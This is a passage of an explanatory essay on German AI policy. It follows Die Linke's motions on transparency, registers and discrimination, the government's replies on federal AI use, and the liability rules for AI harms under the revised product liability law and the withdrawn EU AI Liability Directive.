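A learning system may combine thousands of inputs in ways that even its developers cannot describe. This limits what anyone can explain about the whole system, but a single decision is easier to explain. An official who doesn't understand the program's inner workings can still remove the former flatmate from the claimant's data, run the program again and see whether the flag disappears.

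One limit of this method is that several different changes might each have cleared her, so whoever writes the explanation can choose the one that reflects best on the office. The method also works poorly if the caseworker has asked a chatbot whether her file looks suspicious, because slightly rewording the question may change the answer. A strict right to an explanation could amount to a ban on such uses.

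Die Linke took a harder line in 2026. Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026), in *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*, argued that courts can review an official decision only if they can trace how the authority reached it, and that AI systems lack this traceability. The first point is sound, and the AI commission had said much the same about discretionary decisions. But the claim about AI systems is too broad, because anyone can follow the written rules of rule-based AI step by step, and the Bundesregierung (2024) had pointed to this kind of AI for decisions in which the law leaves officials no discretion.

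Companies also object that an explanation may give away trade secrets. For this reason, SCHUFA had refused to disclose how it weighted different factors. In the Austrian case, the court required a company that claims secrecy to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The motion had no such procedure. The court's procedure spares companies from having to publish their formulas, but the customer may wait a long time for an answer.

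### Labels, standards and an algorithm inspectorate

People cannot detect every kind of discrimination by using their individual rights. The claimant may learn why the program flagged her, but not whether it flags honest migrants twice as often as other honest people. Someone has to examine many decisions together to find that out, so Die Linke also wanted more outside scrutiny.

One demand was for clear labels on AI-generated content that is public or "not purely private". This could include a letter about the claimant's benefits if a language model wrote it. The AI Act requires no visible label on such a letter. It requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. It also requires disclosure of AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Lemke and her colleagues called the exceptions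 far-reaching and asked the government to create general labelling duties together with the federal states, which are responsible for media law.

In June 2026 the weekly *Die Zeit* reported that AI had written at least one speech by the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, in full. Lemke's group then asked a parliamentary question about it, which the Bundesregierung (2026) answered on 31 July. The 2023 demand would have required the ministry to label such a speech when publishing it. Under the AI Act, the ministry could probably avoid this if an official had checked the text and the ministry took responsibility for it. But because ordinary word processors now include AI functions, a broad duty could put the same label on nearly every official text, and readers would then learn little from it.

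The 2023 motion also asked the government to press for more transparency in the bodies that write technical standards, and for binding rights of participation for researchers, civil society and under-represented groups. These bodies have considerable influence because a system that follows a recognised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. The Act requires providers to look for bias, for example, but a standard may settle how to measure it and what counts as adequate testing. Engineers can advise on the measurement, but how much unequal treatment to tolerate is a political choice. European consumer organisations and trade unions can already join this work, generally without a vote. Die Linke did not specify how many seats such groups should have or whether they should vote. Small organisations would need money to send people to years of meetings.

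In the AI commission, the SPD had proposed without success an inspectorate to check algorithms, known as the "Algorithmen-TÜV" after the associations that inspect cars in Germany. Die Linke's 2023 motion did not mention an Algorithmen-TÜV. Its nearest equivalents were official inspection before sale and, for the government's own systems, a yearly review by an independent body.

### What the parliamentary questions revealed

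Year after year, Die Linke asked the government which federal authorities use AI, for what purpose, and who has assessed the risk. Anke Domscheit-Berg led the questions up to 2024, with Sitte as the second signatory, and Lemke took over in 2025. The totals below are the group's own, from the preambles that the Bundesregierung reprinted with its replies in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Government's reply | AI uses, as counted by Die Linke | Risk assessment |
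|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Over 80 | A risk model in almost no case |
| May 2023 | Over 100 | Reference to the draft AI Act |
| July 2024 | Over 200 | Government still examining what the Act's risk classes meant for its own systems |
| November 2025 | No total | Each authority rates its own systems |

Fewer than 200 systems may have been in daily use in 2024, because the government's list included prototypes and feasibility studies. Many entries are harmless. The environment agency located wind turbines on satellite images, and the medicines authority was developing early warnings of drug shortages. The Foreign Office sorted emails from the public to send a suitable standard reply. The labour ministry was testing an app, based partly on ChatGPT, that summarises what associations demand in their comments on draft laws. The government stated that none of these systems took fully automated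 decisions.

When asked why it had hardly ever used a risk model, the Bundesregierung (2022) replied that it was still testing what AI could do, that most of the systems were not fully automated, and that the uses were too varied for a single model. It also said it was taking the recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission and the AI commission into account. The points about testing and automation are reasonable for a wind turbine map. They are weaker for any system that deals with people, because a software recommendation can still influence an official, and a test phase is a good time to look for risks.

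The main text of the later replies does not show how many systems the authorities had assessed, because the government put the details for individual systems in annexes or referred to a public register. The Bundesregierung (2025) also said it could no longer list every use, since firewalls and office software now contain AI components. Reporting on the 2025 reply, heise online's *Invisible Revolution* highlighted image recognition for identifying war victims in Ukraine and models the migration office uses to assess migration movements.

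The government withheld almost all information about the intelligence services, law enforcement and the armed forces, even in classified form. It argued that opponents could infer these agencies' capabilities or corrupt the data the agencies use. That is a plausible reason to keep technical details from the public, but a less convincing one for telling parliament almost nothing, especially as police and intelligence services can intervene deeply in people's lives.

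Die Linke's proposed register was meant to close such gaps. In 2023 the group wanted the government to enter every AI system of the federal administration in a public register and have specially qualified staff rate each system's risk on a standard scale. An independent body would examine each system every year for necessity, efficiency and sustainability. The criteria for the yearly review did not include discrimination, so the initial risk rating would have had to cover it.

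The government has since built a register, the "Marketplace of AI Possibilities" (MaKI). It lists what each system does and its risk class under the AI Act, and helps authorities reuse each other's software. Five federal states and some municipalities have tested it. Lemke's group described entry as voluntary and asked whether the government planned a complete and compulsory register. In reply, the government referred to its existing rules, which allow exceptions for security and secrecy. The AI Act will require public authorities to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, but not the many systems classed as less risky. An authority that rated its own system's risk too low would therefore also avoid that duty.

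### The 2026 motion

Lemke and 27 other named members tabled a new motion with their group on 17 March 2026. It cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and money was unlawfully reclaimed. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. According to the motion, the people made to repay money had names that did not appear Dutch. This is slightly inaccurate, because the program that selected applications for checks used nationality, rather than names, as a risk factor.

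Amnesty International reported in 2021 that an official had to review each application the program selected, but the program gave no reason for the high score. Without an explanation, the human review was of little use. Software was only part of the problem, since strict rules could force parents to repay an entire year's allowance over a small mistake.

The Dutch case is a strong argument for the individual rights that Sitte's group demanded in 2023, but the 2026 motion does not repeat them. By then EU law partly covered them. The motion concentrates on which systems authorities may use and how they must check them. It keeps the public register and now explicitly asks the government to publish the risk ratings in it. The government would have to rate its systems at least by the classes of the AI Act. Lemke's group complained that authorities had consistently rated their systems, including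 chatbots, as low or minimal risk, and had not classified some at all. The Act places chatbots above the minimal level, but for an ordinary chatbot it mainly requires telling users that they are dealing with a machine.

The 2026 motion does not include the yearly independent review. Instead, it would require the administration to know what data a system was trained on, check the data for bias and monitor the results continuously. The group also asked to update anti-discrimination law, which it said has a gap for automated decisions, and to ban AI that monitors employees' performance or assigns them work according to personal characteristics.

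The strictest new demand is that the federal administration use no AI that carries a danger of racist, sexist or ableist discrimination. In the motion's explanatory notes, the group concedes that developers can hardly rule out bias in systems trained on very large datasets, such as language models. Taken literally, the demand would bar language models from the federal administration, although the group considers them sensible for translation and transcription in the same notes. A limit on their use in decisions about people would be easier to defend. The motion also includes an item on partly autonomous decisions in sensitive areas, but the sentence lacks a verb in the preliminary printed version, so it is unclear whether the group wanted to forbid such uses or only restrict them.

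On 10 June 2026, the digital committee recommended rejecting the motion. The CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD voted against it, while the Greens and Die Linke voted for it. According to the committee's report, the Bundestag's *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (2026), the AfD objected that the motion would slow competition, innovation and efficiency. The SPD thought that developments in Europe had overtaken the motion and that the government's bill on the AI Act fulfilled its central aims. That bill settled who supervises AI in Germany but did not provide the complete register of federal systems that Die Linke had sought since 2023. The Greens found the motion heavily focused on risks but called the dangers real, and said the state should set an example with transparent systems and clear risk assessments.

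## Liability and consumer protection

People can use a right to an explanation to get a wrong decision corrected, but it does not compensate them for harm already done. To get compensation, they normally have to prove that somebody was at fault or that a product was defective, and that this caused the harm. This is difficult with AI because the company that built or runs the system holds the evidence, such as test results and logs.

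The 2023 motion by Sitte and colleagues, which sets out Die Linke's demands for the AI Act, includes none on compensation. The closest clause concerns who has to obey the Act. Other politicians and experts had been proposing changes to liability law since 2019, and some went further than the motion.

### Who pays for a broken wrist

Suppose a courier company sends small delivery robots along the pavement. One fails to recognise a woman in a white coat against the low sun, runs into her and breaks her wrist. She is a self-employed hairdresser and loses €6,000 in six weeks without work. She could sue the courier company, which operates the robot, or the manufacturer. A real case would also depend on how traffic law classifies the robot, but this example leaves that aside.

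German civil law generally applies fault-based liability, which means that people pay for damage only if they caused it deliberately or carelessly. The hairdresser would have to show, for example, that the courier company never cleaned the robot's camera and that this caused the collision, but the maintenance records are in the company's office. If the company did everything properly, she gets no compensation.

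Under a reversed burden of proof, liability still depends on fault, but the defendant has to prove that it was not at fault. The courier company would have to show that it had maintained the robot and followed up reports of near misses. It would have to pay if it had no records, but if its records were in order, the hairdresser would still bear the loss.

Under strict liability, fault does not matter. The keeper of a car in Germany generally has to pay when the car injures a pedestrian, because the keeper benefits from something dangerous. If this rule applied to the robot, the hairdresser would only have to prove that it hit her and what the injury cost. The government wants such a rule for e-scooters to make claims easier for injured people, and the Bundestag scheduled a vote on its bill for 9 July 2026, according to *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (Hausding,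 2026).

The case for strict liability is that the operator can spread the cost. If the company makes 200,000 deliveries a year, €6,000 comes to three cents per delivery, while the hairdresser would have to bear the full amount alone. The objection is that the company also pays for accidents it could not have prevented. If this makes robots too expensive, the company may go back to vans, which can cause injuries more serious than a broken wrist.

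Product liability, which applies to the manufacturer, lies between these rules. The hairdresser does not have to show that anyone was careless, but she must prove that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A robot that overlooks one pedestrian in a million might not count as defective. An expert would need the software and the camera recordings to settle the question.

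### The proposals of 2019 and 2020

The Data Ethics Commission called compensation indispensable to any ethically acceptable framework, alongside criminal law and official penalties. It thought the complexity and growing "autonomy" of algorithmic systems would strain the existing law, and recommended a full review covering more than machine learning.

The commission rejected the idea of an "electronic person", which the European Parliament had raised in 2017 and which would make an autonomous system a legal person, liable for the harm it causes. The commission considered any analogy between human and machine ethically indefensible, and thought that a new type of company would solve nothing. The system would have no money of its own, so a claimant could collect only what somebody else had paid in on its behalf.

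The commission preferred to treat a machine's mistake like an employee's. If a bank uses an autonomous system to check a customer's creditworthiness, it should be at least as liable as if an employee had done the check. Otherwise the bank could argue that no human had been careless. The commission cited section 278 of the Civil Code, which covers people who already have a legal relationship, such as a bank and its customer. It would offer less protection to a pedestrian who has never dealt with the courier company.

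For other cases, the commission thought legislators would very likely have to update the EU's product liability rules from the 1980s, and also adjust fault-based liability, create new kinds of strict liability, or both. The choice should depend partly on how much harm a system could do.

The European Commission raised similar questions in its report on safety and liability, published with the White Paper in February 2020. It asked whether EU law should make clear that software is a product and whether injured people needed a lighter burden of proof. It also sought views on combining strict liability with compulsory insurance for AI that poses a particular risk to the public.

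Germany's governing parties, the CDU/CSU and SPD, answered in a Bundestag motion of September 2020 that liability law did not need to be rewritten as a whole, and they warned against rules so strict that they would prevent innovation. But they wanted operators of high-risk systems to be responsible for "any damage" their AI does to the legally protected interests of others, and compared these operators with keepers of animals and vehicles. They also wanted to rethink when the law judges a product's safety, since updates or further learning may change an AI system after its sale.

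Two parties that otherwise worried about overregulation asked for more on this point than Die Linke did three years later. Under their rule, if the robot counted as high-risk, the hairdresser would receive her €6,000 without a dispute over maintenance.

### Provider or deployer

In its clause, Die Linke asked for clear definitions of provider and deployer, and for responsibility for complying with the AI Act to rest with one or the other in a way that is legally certain, binding and unalterable. The group gave no reason, but the aim was probably to stop companies from passing responsibility back and forth. Otherwise, a large software company could write into its contracts that the customer takes over every legal duty, and a small customer could hardly refuse.

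"Unalterable" responsibility becomes a problem when a customer changes the software it bought. The supermarket chain might retrain its applicant-ranking program on its own personnel files, which may be biased. If responsibility had to stay with the software company, that company would be liable for data it has never seen, but making the chain responsible from the start would require it to vouch for original training data it cannot inspect.

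The AI Act splits duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider is responsible for those that apply before sale, including the conformity assessment. The deployer must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then hand over the information the new one needs. A change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first conformity assessment and affects compliance with the Act, or if it alters the system's purpose.

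The supermarket chain would itself probably have to assess the retrained program once the postponed duties begin in December 2027. That is fairer than a fixed assignment of duties, because the duty falls on the company that made the change. It is also less certain, because the chain may not realise that its retraining was substantial, and the software company has a strong incentive to insist that it was.

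Die Linke's worry about contracts also has some basis in the final text. A company that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system becomes the provider under the Act, but the two can divide the obligations differently by contract. The group could have asked for a ban on such agreements without using the word "unalterable".

These rules do not entitle a rejected applicant to compensation, so the applicant has to claim it under another law. If a company breaches the AI Act, the authority can fine it, but the fine goes to the state. Proof of a breach can help the applicant in a civil court, where it is useful to know who was responsible for meeting the obligation.

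### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept fault-based liability but made claims easier to prove. Courts would have been able to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court would generally have presumed that it had, though the company could have rebutted this presumption.

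That would have closed one gap in the hairdresser's claim against the courier company, but she would still have had to prove the breach and show that the robot's output caused her injury. The proposal was therefore weaker than reversing the burden of proof for fault, and much weaker than the strict liability the German governing parties had suggested.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. The withdrawal matters most for people whom AI harms in ways other than injury, such as discrimination in recruitment, which the Commission had itself named as a case where the directive would help.

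### The new Product Liability Act

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to transpose it. Germany narrowly met the deadline. The Bundestag scheduled the final vote for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the coalition announced that week that parliament had passed the act (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The act takes effect on 9 December and covers apps, other software and AI systems. Consumers can also claim for lost data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

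Carsten Müller, who chaired the legal affairs committee's hearing on the bill on 13 April 2026, called it the first comprehensive reform since 1989. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung* (2026), the act exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. If the manufacturer is out of reach, an injured person may under certain conditions sue the importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative, a supplier or an online platform.

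The old act already covered the delivery robot as a physical object. The new one makes it easier for the hairdresser to prove her case. If she sets out a coherent claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant material, such as the camera recordings. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. Under the directive, a court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and she shows that one is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove the defect. These rules apply only to products that come onto the market after 9 December, so they do not help her if an older robot hit her.

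The courier company is not a manufacturer, so a claim against it would normally remain fault-based. But if it substantially modifies its robots outside the manufacturer's control, for example by retraining them to drive faster through crowds, it is liable as a manufacturer itself.

This rule makes the manufacturer's consent important. The draft used the word "Einverständnis" (agreement) for a manufacturer's consent to a change. In its *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), Bitkom objected that this was not a legal term and asked for the directive's wording, under which the manufacturer has authorised or consented to the change. The difference could decide who pays if a manufacturer knew about the retraining and said nothing. Bitkom was asking for more precise wording here, whereas in 2019 it claimed that existing liability law should be enough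 in most cases.

The act does not introduce the strict liability for operators that the governing parties had wanted in 2020. Christiane Wendehorst, a former co-chair of the Data Ethics Commission, wrote in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the government was trying to transpose the directive one-to-one, although EU law did not oblige it to. This suggests that Germany could have added its own rules outside the area the directive harmonises.

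The directive also doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses. A woman rejected for a job by a biased program therefore cannot claim against the software company under the new act. German equal treatment law gives her a claim against the employer and already eases the burden of proof. If she can show signs of discrimination on a protected ground, the employer has to prove there was none. But she may never find such signs if she doesn't know how the program scored her, so the transparency Die Linke demanded would also have made compensation easier to get.

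### Trade secrets and presumed defects

Rupert Bellinghausen, who has represented companies in product liability cases for 30 years, spoke at the hearing for the German Bar Association and welcomed much of the bill. He saw no reason why makers of AI should be less liable than makers of hardware, and accepted that claimants need help because they cannot look inside an AI system. But he objected to the number of presumptions. If an artificial hip fails in a patient who runs marathons, the manufacturer may find it very hard to show that the running was to blame. He feared American conditions, in which companies settle before a court has examined the facts, and insurance premiums and prices rise.

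That danger depends largely on how readily judges accept a presumption, and they have not yet applied the new act. In one respect, a manufacturer can defend a robot more easily than a hip implant, because a robot usually records what it was doing.

Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce was more worried about disclosure, because a manufacturer might have to reveal source code or unpublished research to avoid losing the case. The bill required courts to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and let them punish misuse of a secret with a fine of up to €100,000 or a year's detention. Kulaga thought this was too little protection, because a stolen algorithm may be worth far more than the fine, and he wanted safeguards that would prevent leaks.

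Gabriele Bernhardt of the Baden-Württemberg consumer centre, a member of the federation vzbv, called the reform overdue and praised the rules on platforms and representatives. She also wanted foreign manufacturers to give their representatives enough money to pay claims. Otherwise, a claimant could win a case against a representative in Germany and still receive nothing.

Bernhardt also asked for closer use of market surveillance authorities' knowledge of a product, perhaps even before a lawsuit. The official inspections Die Linke wanted would have produced such knowledge for every high-risk system. However, the group did not propose giving injured people access to the inspection files, a step that would have linked its main demand to compensation.

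### Lawsuits by consumer associations

Few people would sue alone over a small loss, even if many others suffered it too. For example, a faulty update that deletes photos from 40,000 phones could cost each owner €60, or €2.4 million in total. The Data Ethics Commission described lawsuits by competitors and consumer associations as a central means of controlling algorithmic systems, because associations can sue without waiting for an authority to act or getting a mandate from each person affected.

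Germany extended these rights in a law the Bundestag passed in July 2023, the same month it debated Die Linke's motion. Recognised consumer associations can now sue a company to make it pay registered consumers directly. The consumers' claims have to be essentially alike, so the law suits a case like the deleted photos better than a series of different injuries.

The medical technology association BVMed (2026) warned its members that easier access to collective lawsuits, together with outside investors who finance them, increases their risk. Kulaga suspected that a competitor might secretly pay for such a case to get at a company's trade secrets. He said nobody could rule this out and called third-party funding largely unregulated. But the 2023 law bars an association from suing with money from a competitor of the defendant, requires it to disclose the source of any outside funding and limits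 the funder's share to 10%. "Largely unregulated" better describes cases where a firm buys up individual claims and sues in its own name.

The law covers only consumers' claims against businesses. A bank's customers could use it if a faulty credit check had cost them all money in the same way, but job applicants cannot. Nor can people on benefits when a jobcentre's software wrongly marks them as suspects, although Die Linke had named people on benefits among those most exposed to discrimination by AI.
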